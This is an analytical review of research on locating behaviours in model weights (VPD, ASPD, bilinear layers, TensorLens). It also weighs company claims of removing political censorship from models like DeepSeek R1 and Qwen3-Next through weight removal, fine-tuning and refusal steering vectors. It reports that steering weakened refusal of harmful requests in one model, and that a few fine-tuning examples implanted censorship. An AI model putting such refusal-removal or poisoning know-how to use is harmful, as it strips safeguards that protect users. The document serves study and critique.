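| Test | 6 subcomponents, found without adversarial ablations | 150 subcomponents, found with them |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "her" with only these kept | 0.895 | 1.000 |
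| Probability of "her" with the others adversarially ablated | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two simple pathways. One carries the information that the subject is female from "princess" to the next word, and the other responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. Removing one subcomponent of the first pathway from the full model changed its top prediction to "his". For "The prince lost", the adversarial search found 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the earlier 150.

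The six are enough to produce the right word, but they are not the whole mechanism, because many of the other 144 suppress competing predictions. A small set of weights that reproduces a refusal on its own could be just as incomplete. Such an incomplete set would pass only the easier half of concentration, one of the four tests used to judge localization.

The second case concerned closing a bracket. After "< u , v", the model predicted ">" with probability 0.547. The adversarial search found 158 subcomponents. Removing one MLP subcomponent lowered the probability to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then favored other closing symbols, so it still detected that something was open but mostly failed to identify which kind. Removing these two subcomponents had a fairly specific effect, although it was measured on one prompt.

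### Editing one subcomponent by hand

The researchers also used VPD to edit a behavior. They found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that responded to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the write direction of one subcomponent with a direction that favors the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as the surprised face ":o".

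The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on the same matrix to produce ":o" while changing as little else as possible. Adapters trained on only ten examples disturbed the words around the emoticon less than the manual edit did, but disturbed text in general more. Adapters trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the manual edit did.

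Ordinary fine-tuning was therefore more precise once there were enough examples. The researchers call their example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They also redirected an existing response and didn't test whether removing the subcomponent would remove emoticons.

### Does it work on larger models?

DeepSeek R1 has ten thousand times as many weights as the model in these experiments. VPD also takes a lot of compute for the size of the model it analyzes. Based on its published dimensions, the network that assigns causal importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the analyzed model.

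*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested VPD on one matrix from each of three larger models and compared it with the paper's own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). ASPD ties each rank-one piece of a matrix to a learned feature of the model's activations and switches the piece on only when that feature is active. The active pieces together have to reproduce the output of that matrix, whereas VPD evaluates pieces by the output of the whole model.

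Their first test was the same odd-one-out task, where guessing is right 20% of the time. In the second, they removed the pieces that most affected a chosen feature and compared the change in that feature with the change in all others. The table compares the selectivity of this removal with that of removing the same number of random pieces, so 1 means no better than random.

| Test | Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
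|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out | VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Odd one out | ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Selectivity of removal | VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Selectivity of removal | ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

VPD did no better than chance on the two larger models, even when Cao and colleagues ignored low importances, as Bushnaq and colleagues had done. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, and VPD may do better when it decomposes a whole model at once. Still, this discouraging result is the only direct evidence here about VPD in models of this size.

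ASPD scored better and was several times more selective than a random removal, but it was still far from isolating a behavior. In Qwen-3-8B, the change in the target feature was only 0.053 times the change in the other features, so most of the effect fell outside the target.

### Bilinear MLPs

VPD has to learn its pieces from data partly because the nonlinear function in an MLP makes the layer hard to analyze from its weights alone. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, study a layer without that function. A modern MLP typically multiplies two sets of numbers together, after passing one set through a nonlinear function σ. Leaving out σ gives a bilinear layer:

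g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Neuron a computes (wₐ·x)(vₐ·x), where wₐ and vₐ are its rows in the two matrices. This is a weighted sum of products of input pairs, in which xᵢxⱼ has weight wₐᵢvₐⱼ. The weights for all neurons form a third-order tensor that describes the layer exactly, with one index for the neuron and two for the inputs.

To analyze it, one picks an output direction, such as the one that raises the score for the digit 3. Adding up the neurons' contributions to that direction gives a single symmetric matrix Q, which has perpendicular eigenvectors qᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ. The output in the chosen direction is then:

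xᵀQx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

For example, a neuron that multiplies two inputs computes x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². One eigenvector responds to the sum of the inputs and the other to their difference. With inputs 3 and 1, the two terms are 4 and −1, which add up to 3.

Pearce and colleagues trained such layers to recognize handwritten digits. In a model 300 dimensions wide, keeping only the ten largest eigenvectors for each digit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Many of the leading eigenvectors looked like whole digits or recognizable strokes. Models of the same size trained from different starting points had similar leading eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of around 0.9 for about the top five. The clearest images required adding noise and a penalty on large weights during training.

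Ranking by size worked well here, but a large term could be misleading on its own. The images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. A negative eigenvector that responds to horizontal strokes probably cancels this effect. Deleting that negative term could make the model mistake 4s for 1s, even though the term doesn't look specific to 4s. Squaring also makes an eigenvector respond equally to a pattern and its opposite, so one eigenvector can represent two different things.

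There is less evidence for language models. Pearce and colleagues report promising early results on small models trained on children's stories, and they fine-tuned TinyLlama-1.1B into a bilinear version. The later paper *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) reports low-rank structure across various tasks and describes bilinear layers as a replacement for ordinary MLPs. A finished model with ordinary MLPs must first be converted through more training, which could change what the model refuses. The full analysis of several layers also branches at each layer, so the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth.

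### TensorLens

*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) uses a tensor to describe a transformer's computation on a single input. Fixing the input also fixes the attention patterns, and one can then replace each nonlinear function with the factor by which it multiplied its input. The whole model becomes one linear map from the input to the output. This map is a fourth-order tensor, with a token index and a dimension index for both the input and the output. For 128 tokens and a residual stream 768 numbers wide, it has 9.7 billion entries.

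Atad and colleagues used the tensor to rank input tokens by importance. In BERT, masking the tokens it ranked highest changed the final representation more than masking those chosen by any of eight other rankings. The results were less clear for models that predict the next token, the kind that refuses requests. Memory use limited the experiments to models of about a billion parameters. The tensor also changes with every prompt, so it can help explain a single answer but doesn't divide the weights into removable parts.

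### How these methods differ from an MPO

| Method | What it optimizes | Whether data and causal effects enter | Whether parts may overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPO built by TT-SVD | Small squared error in the weights at a given size | Neither | No, the terms at a bond are perpendicular |
| VPD | Few important pieces per token, with the same output under ablation | Both | Yes |
| ASPD | Few active features that reproduce the activations and the matrix's output | Data do, but causal effects only in later tests | Yes |
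| Bilinear eigenvectors | Nothing after training, since the decomposition is exact | Neither | Only between different output directions |
| TensorLens | Nothing, since it rewrites one computation exactly | Data do | It has no separate parts |

Building an MPO with TT-SVD can therefore discard a small term in the weights that VPD would count as important because it determines whether the model refuses.

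VPD and ASPD use data to choose among the many overlapping sets of pieces that add up to the same matrix. A tensor with three or more indices can instead be split by the canonical polyadic decomposition, which Tarasov and colleagues describe. It writes the tensor as a sum of rank-one terms that needn't be perpendicular. Under certain conditions, an exact decomposition is unique apart from the order and scaling of its terms, so it has no equivalent of an MPO's gauge freedom. But finding the smallest number of terms is computationally intractable in general, and a best approximation with a given number of terms may not exist. If the tensor comes from splitting neuron numbers into digits, its terms still depend on how the neurons are numbered.

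A developer could also apply VPD's objective to an MPO by learning a causal importance for each bond direction and ablating those directions adversarially. This would at least test whether bond terms can separate behaviors. It would require prompts, model outputs and a lot of training, none of which TT-SVD uses.

None of the experiments described here tested refusal. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed was trained only to predict text, so it had no refusals learned from chat training. They suggest applying VPD to only the weight difference produced by fine-tuning, and Cao and colleagues propose something similar for ASPD, but both leave this to future work. To test refusal, researchers could decompose the weight difference between a chat model and its base version, using both refused and ordinary requests. They could then remove the subcomponents that matter only for the refused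 requests and compare the effect with that of removing an equally large set of SVD terms or bond terms.

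## Commercial models said to have had censorship cut out

Since November 2025, Multiverse Computing has released several models that it says no longer censor political topics. It says it changed some by removing specific weights and others by using a steering vector, a direction added to a model's internal activations while it runs. Only removing weights could show that censorship is located in an identifiable part of the model, and the company has published much less evidence about those models than about the steered ones.

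### DeepSeek R1 Slim

DeepSeek R1 Slim, the release that introduced the claim, is a compressed version of R1. Multiverse Computing says it removed more than 300 billion of R1's 671 billion parameters, choosing those that contributed least to overall performance. It says it was also able to "locate specific weights storing political topic restrictions" and remove them. It then healed the model to restore its accuracy.

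Multiverse Computing elsewhere calls the model "55% compressed", which could mean either that 55% of the original parameters remain, with about 300 billion removed, or that 55% were removed, which is about 369 billion.

The announcement omits a more important number, which is how many weights held the censorship. It also doesn't identify the layers or matrices involved, or explain how the company told these weights apart from the rest. In one passage the company says it removed the weights, but in another it says it "identified and adjusted parameters associated with topic-level restrictions". Adjusting parameters could describe almost any fine-tuning. The published CompactifAI method doesn't supply the missing details, because its developers report no experiment on refusals.

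The company names six benchmarks on which R1 Slim had "minimal accuracy loss", but gives no scores. It also says, without figures, that it left the model's safety behavior unchanged. It says all the steps are documented and reproducible for independent review, but the announcement contains none of that documentation. The announcement also does not describe the healing data or include a control, such as a version of R1 that went through the same healing without any cuts.

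MIT Technology Review reported that the company tested R1 Slim on about 25 questions about restricted topics, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Hack DeepSeek to Speak Freely About Tiananmen Square* that when asked about the constitutional amendment that removed Xi Jinping's term limits, the modified model discussed the dangers of concentrated power instead of repeating the government's position. Thomas Cao of Tufts University's Fletcher School, who is not part of the company, warned in the MIT article that claims to have fully removed censorship may be overstated. Tangermann also notes that censorship may already have affected much of the models' training data, which would make it hard to remove completely.

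A test of 25 questions can show that a model has changed, but it is too small to support the company's statement that "all of the political censorship" stopped affecting its answers. Even if R1 Slim answered 25 randomly chosen questions without censorship, the true censorship rate could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence.

### Censorship that isn't refusal

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test from 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, after discarding any that one of three other models flagged as unsafe. Only 2.7% of R1's censored answers were refusals, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship. In the other 97.3%, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favorable to China. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had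 belonged to China since ancient times.

R1's censorship also covers a wide range of subjects. Naseh and colleagues wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 topics, and R1 censored every answer on 66 of them. A set of 25 questions can't include even one on each topic. The researchers also translated their 10,030 prompts, and R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* compares DeepSeek's reasoning with its final answers on 646 politically sensitive prompts. The reasoning often contained sensitive material that the answers left out or rephrased, so a model can respond to every question and still censor. A judge such as GPT-5 might detect stock answers and omissions, but how many it would detect depends on its instructions, which the R1 Slim announcement does not include.

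### The same censorship, removed by fine-tuning alone

Several months before R1 Slim, the American company Perplexity released an uncensored version of R1. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a model that keeps all 671 billion of R1's parameters and was changed only by further training. According to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, experts identified about 300 topics censored in China, and Perplexity fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to 40,000 prompts about them.

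Perplexity then tested the model on 1,000 prompts, using human and AI judges. They rated all of R1 1776's answers uncensored, whereas the original R1 had censored about 85%. Most benchmark scores changed by a few tenths of a percentage point. The largest reported change was a drop from 80.96% to 79.8% on a set of competition math problems.

Naseh and colleagues independently tested R1 1776 on their 10,030 prompts and found none of the censorship patterns they had found in R1. This is much stronger evidence of a change in behavior than anything published about R1 Slim, although it doesn't show that every answer was accurate.

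Censorship rates depend heavily on the test. In Perplexity's evaluation, DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored roughly 73% of sensitive prompts. Naseh and colleagues found a rate of 13.4% for the same model, even though they had chosen prompts that R1 always censored. The two tests used different prompts and definitions of censorship, so their rates can't be compared directly.

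Retraining alone removed R1's censorship in R1 1776, and R1 Slim was also retrained. If the healing data included factual answers about Tiananmen Square or Taiwan, healing could explain the whole change. If it didn't, healing is a less likely explanation but still possible, because fine-tuning on benign instructions can also weaken refusals.

The healing data might not need to contain many such answers. In another experiment, Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few censored answers about Taiwan. With thirty censored answers, the model censored its responses to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, with little effect on its math and science scores. With ten, the rate was 82%. Ten copies of the same refusal sentence raised it to 98.5%, which fits Labunets's argument that stock wording concentrates what a model learns. The censorship also spread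 to other sensitive Chinese topics. The experiment shows that a tiny part of the training data can change a model's political answers, though removing censorship may take more examples than adding it.

The source of the healing data matters as well, because companies often retrain a compressed model on answers from the original. There is conflicting evidence on whether this passes on censorship:

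- DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1's help. Naseh and colleagues found that these models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the 10,030 prompts. They had started as Qwen and Llama models, and the researchers didn't measure how much they censored before this training.
- Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash did not inherit its censorship. The test used 152 pairs of prompts and a single pairing of models, and it didn't establish why the censorship failed to carry over.
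- Staunstrup (2026), in *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI*, describes other research in which a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers could inherit some of its censorship.

Perplexity published the weights of R1 1776, so anyone can subtract R1's weights from them and examine what fine-tuning changed. The R1 Slim announcement doesn't allow for this, because Multiverse Computing announced the model as a service through its own API and Amazon's marketplace. Even with R1 Slim's weights, a researcher would find the effects of compression, targeted removal and healing mixed together.

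The weight-removal claim nevertheless appears in the research literature. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists targeted weight editing or compression, alongside fine-tuning, as a way to remove R1's censorship. It concludes that the censorship is neither "a thin detachable mask" nor an unchangeable part of the model. R1 1776 is good evidence that the censorship can be changed, but nothing published about R1 Slim shows how separable it is from the rest of the model.

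### Steering instead of cutting

Five weeks after R1 Slim, Multiverse Computing released an uncensored version of Qwen3-Next-80B, a Chinese reasoning model with 80 billion parameters. The company says in its *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025) that it used no new training data and added no parameters. It also published its evaluation code and test questions. The model's description, *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored*, advertises "No model surgery" and attributes the change to steering vectors.

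In the results published with the release, refusals fell from 92.65% to 25.96% on one set of questions about Chinese politics and from 69.47% to 1.05% on another. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, they fell only from 99% to 98%. The change was less specific on adversarial harmful prompts, where refusals fell from 97% to 88%.

The method comes from *Refusal Steering*, by the company's researchers García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025). They derived their vectors from models' activations while the models refused some prompts and answered others. They used a language model to judge the answers, counting state-approved narratives and evasions as refusals.

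Their main results varied by model. The last column gives scores on engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test.

| Model | Political questions refused | Harmful requests refused | Engineering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80B, reasoning | 92.35% → 23.82% | 99% → 99% | 76.9 → 67.7 |
| 4B, reasoning | 81.47% → 34.71% | 98% → 78% | 66.8 → 66.2 |
| 4B, standard | 89.12% → 32.65% | 99% → 55% | 61.6 → 61.2 |

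García-Ferrero and colleagues regard a political refusal rate of about 30% to 40% as a reasonable target, because some of the questions, such as those that incite insurrection, could count as harmful. All three models' rates fell to that range or below it. However, the standard 4B model also began answering almost half of the harmful requests, so steering had weakened refusal in general.

The researchers suggest that the larger model represents different kinds of refusal separately, while the smaller ones merge them. This is plausible, but the comparison also favored the larger model. They tried eight combinations of method and training data on the 80B model and only the best one on the 4B models. The other seven combinations left the 80B model refusing between 81% and 92% of harmful requests. The 99% is somewhat optimistic because they chose the best result after seeing the benchmark scores,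 although the released model's 98% suggests it wasn't a fluke.

The 80B model got worse in a different way, scoring nine points lower on the engineering questions. The released model, which used a modified version of the method, showed no loss in its overall MMLU-Pro score. A separate engineering score would show whether the modification fixed the engineering loss or whether the loss remained but wasn't visible in the average.

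These experiments are the company's best evidence that political refusals can be reduced without much effect on other refusals, but they don't identify weights that store political refusals. A steering vector can counteract a signal no matter which matrices produce it, and the original behavior returns when the steering is switched off.

### A dense vector is still one direction

García-Ferrero and colleagues also argue that refusal is "distributed across many dimensions rather than concentrated in a single direction", whereas Arditi and colleagues had found a single direction. They base this on the 80B model's steering vector at layer 42, where it tracked refusals most closely. Its ten largest coordinates accounted for only 1.9% of its total magnitude.

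The conclusion doesn't follow, because a vector with many nonzero coordinates is still one direction. In a plane, (1, 0) has one nonzero coordinate and (1, 1)/√2 has two, but each is a single direction. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns (1, 1)/√2 into (1, 0). A change of axes can therefore change how dense a vector looks without changing the number of directions that affect refusal.

The model's residual stream is 2,048 numbers wide. For a random direction in a space of that size, the ten largest coordinates account for about 1.9% of the total on average, the same as the figure measured for the steering vector. The steering vector is therefore about as dense as one would expect of a single direction with no special relationship to the coordinate axes.

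To show that refusal needs more than one direction, researchers would have to find other, independent directions that affect it. The studies of refusal cones found such directions in different models. García-Ferrero and colleagues calculated one vector per layer, so the density of that vector can't show whether refusal needs more than one direction.

To write along a dense direction, a layer has to change nearly all of its output numbers, so the weights involved occupy nearly every row of its output matrix. This is evidence against a handful of individual weights producing the signal, but a single rank-one term could still produce it. Density also doesn't determine the bond dimension, since some dense vectors factor along the digits of the neuron numbers and others don't.

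The researchers also conclude that refusal mechanisms operate mainly in the deeper layers, because the correlation between activations and refusals peaked at 0.835 in layer 42. A high correlation shows that the signal is easy to read in that layer, but earlier layers may have produced it. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, many attention heads similarly carried information about harm without contributing much to refusals.

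### GLM, Qwen and Quasar

On July 20, 2026, Multiverse Computing again described its work as removal, saying it had "identified and removed the specific weights responsible" for political restrictions in GLM 5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and Qwen 3.6 27B. It credited its "model optimization technology" and did not mention tensor networks. Eight days later, SiliconANGLE's *AI model compression startup Multiverse raises $570M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reported a funding round that shows how much money depends on the company's technology.

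The company tested the two models on an internal benchmark that combined jailbreak attempts, sensitive questions and Chinese political questions. It says their response rates became comparable to those of Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1, but gives no rates in the text. As with R1 Slim, the company doesn't identify which weights it removed.

Both models also went through healing. Most of GLM 5.1's benchmark scores stayed within one to three points of the original, but its score on the coding test LiveCodeBench rose from 25.60 to 30.16. Removing political restrictions is unlikely to improve coding by that much. Unless the difference is noise, healing probably taught the model something new and could also have changed its political answers.

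The company stresses that it made the change "directly at the weight level" and not through prompts or an external filter, but that phrase could also describe steering. The uncensored Qwen3-Next model has no added parameters or architectural changes, so its existing weights presumably carry the effect of the steering vector. A developer can therefore change a model's weights without finding where the original behavior is stored.

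In September 2026, Multiverse Computing gave a different explanation for another model. Its *Quasar 1.1 438B, the first AI model using quantum-generated data* describes a version of GLM-5.2, the successor to GLM 5.1, compressed by cutting the number of experts in each layer from 256 to 148. The company says GLM-5.2 has built-in refusals and state-aligned framing on political subjects, "none of which compression changes". It attributes the reduction in both to the Refusal Steering method, which is applied while the model runs.

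The published refusal rates cover three models that differ in more than one way:

| Model | What the company did | Political questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Nothing, since this is the original | 71.18% |
| Quasar 1.0 | Compression and healing | 63.75% |
| Quasar 1.1 | Compression, healing on broader data, and steering | 41.00% |

Refusals were already seven points lower in Quasar 1.0, so compression and healing together may have had a small effect. The further drop of almost 23 points in Quasar 1.1 could come from steering, the new healing data or both. Testing Quasar 1.1 with the steering switched off would separate the two effects. Quasar 1.1 refused 93% of harmful requests and Quasar 1.0 refused 92%, so the steering doesn't seem to have weakened those refusals.

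The company says the inherited restrictions "are gone", but Quasar 1.1 still refused 41% of the political questions. If these came from the same test as in the Refusal Steering paper, that rate is slightly above the 30% to 40% the paper considers reasonable. Some of the remaining refusals may be ones any cautious model would give, but the percentage alone can't show how many.

The September statement concerns GLM-5.2, so it doesn't show what the company did to R1. The compression methods may also differ, since Quasar became smaller by losing whole experts, while the company described R1 Slim in terms of tensor networks and a separate search for censorship-related weights. That search could have worked in R1 even if removing experts leaves political refusals in place in GLM-5.2. But the CompactifAI name on a model is no evidence that compression removed its censorship, because the company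 says that compression did not remove Quasar's.
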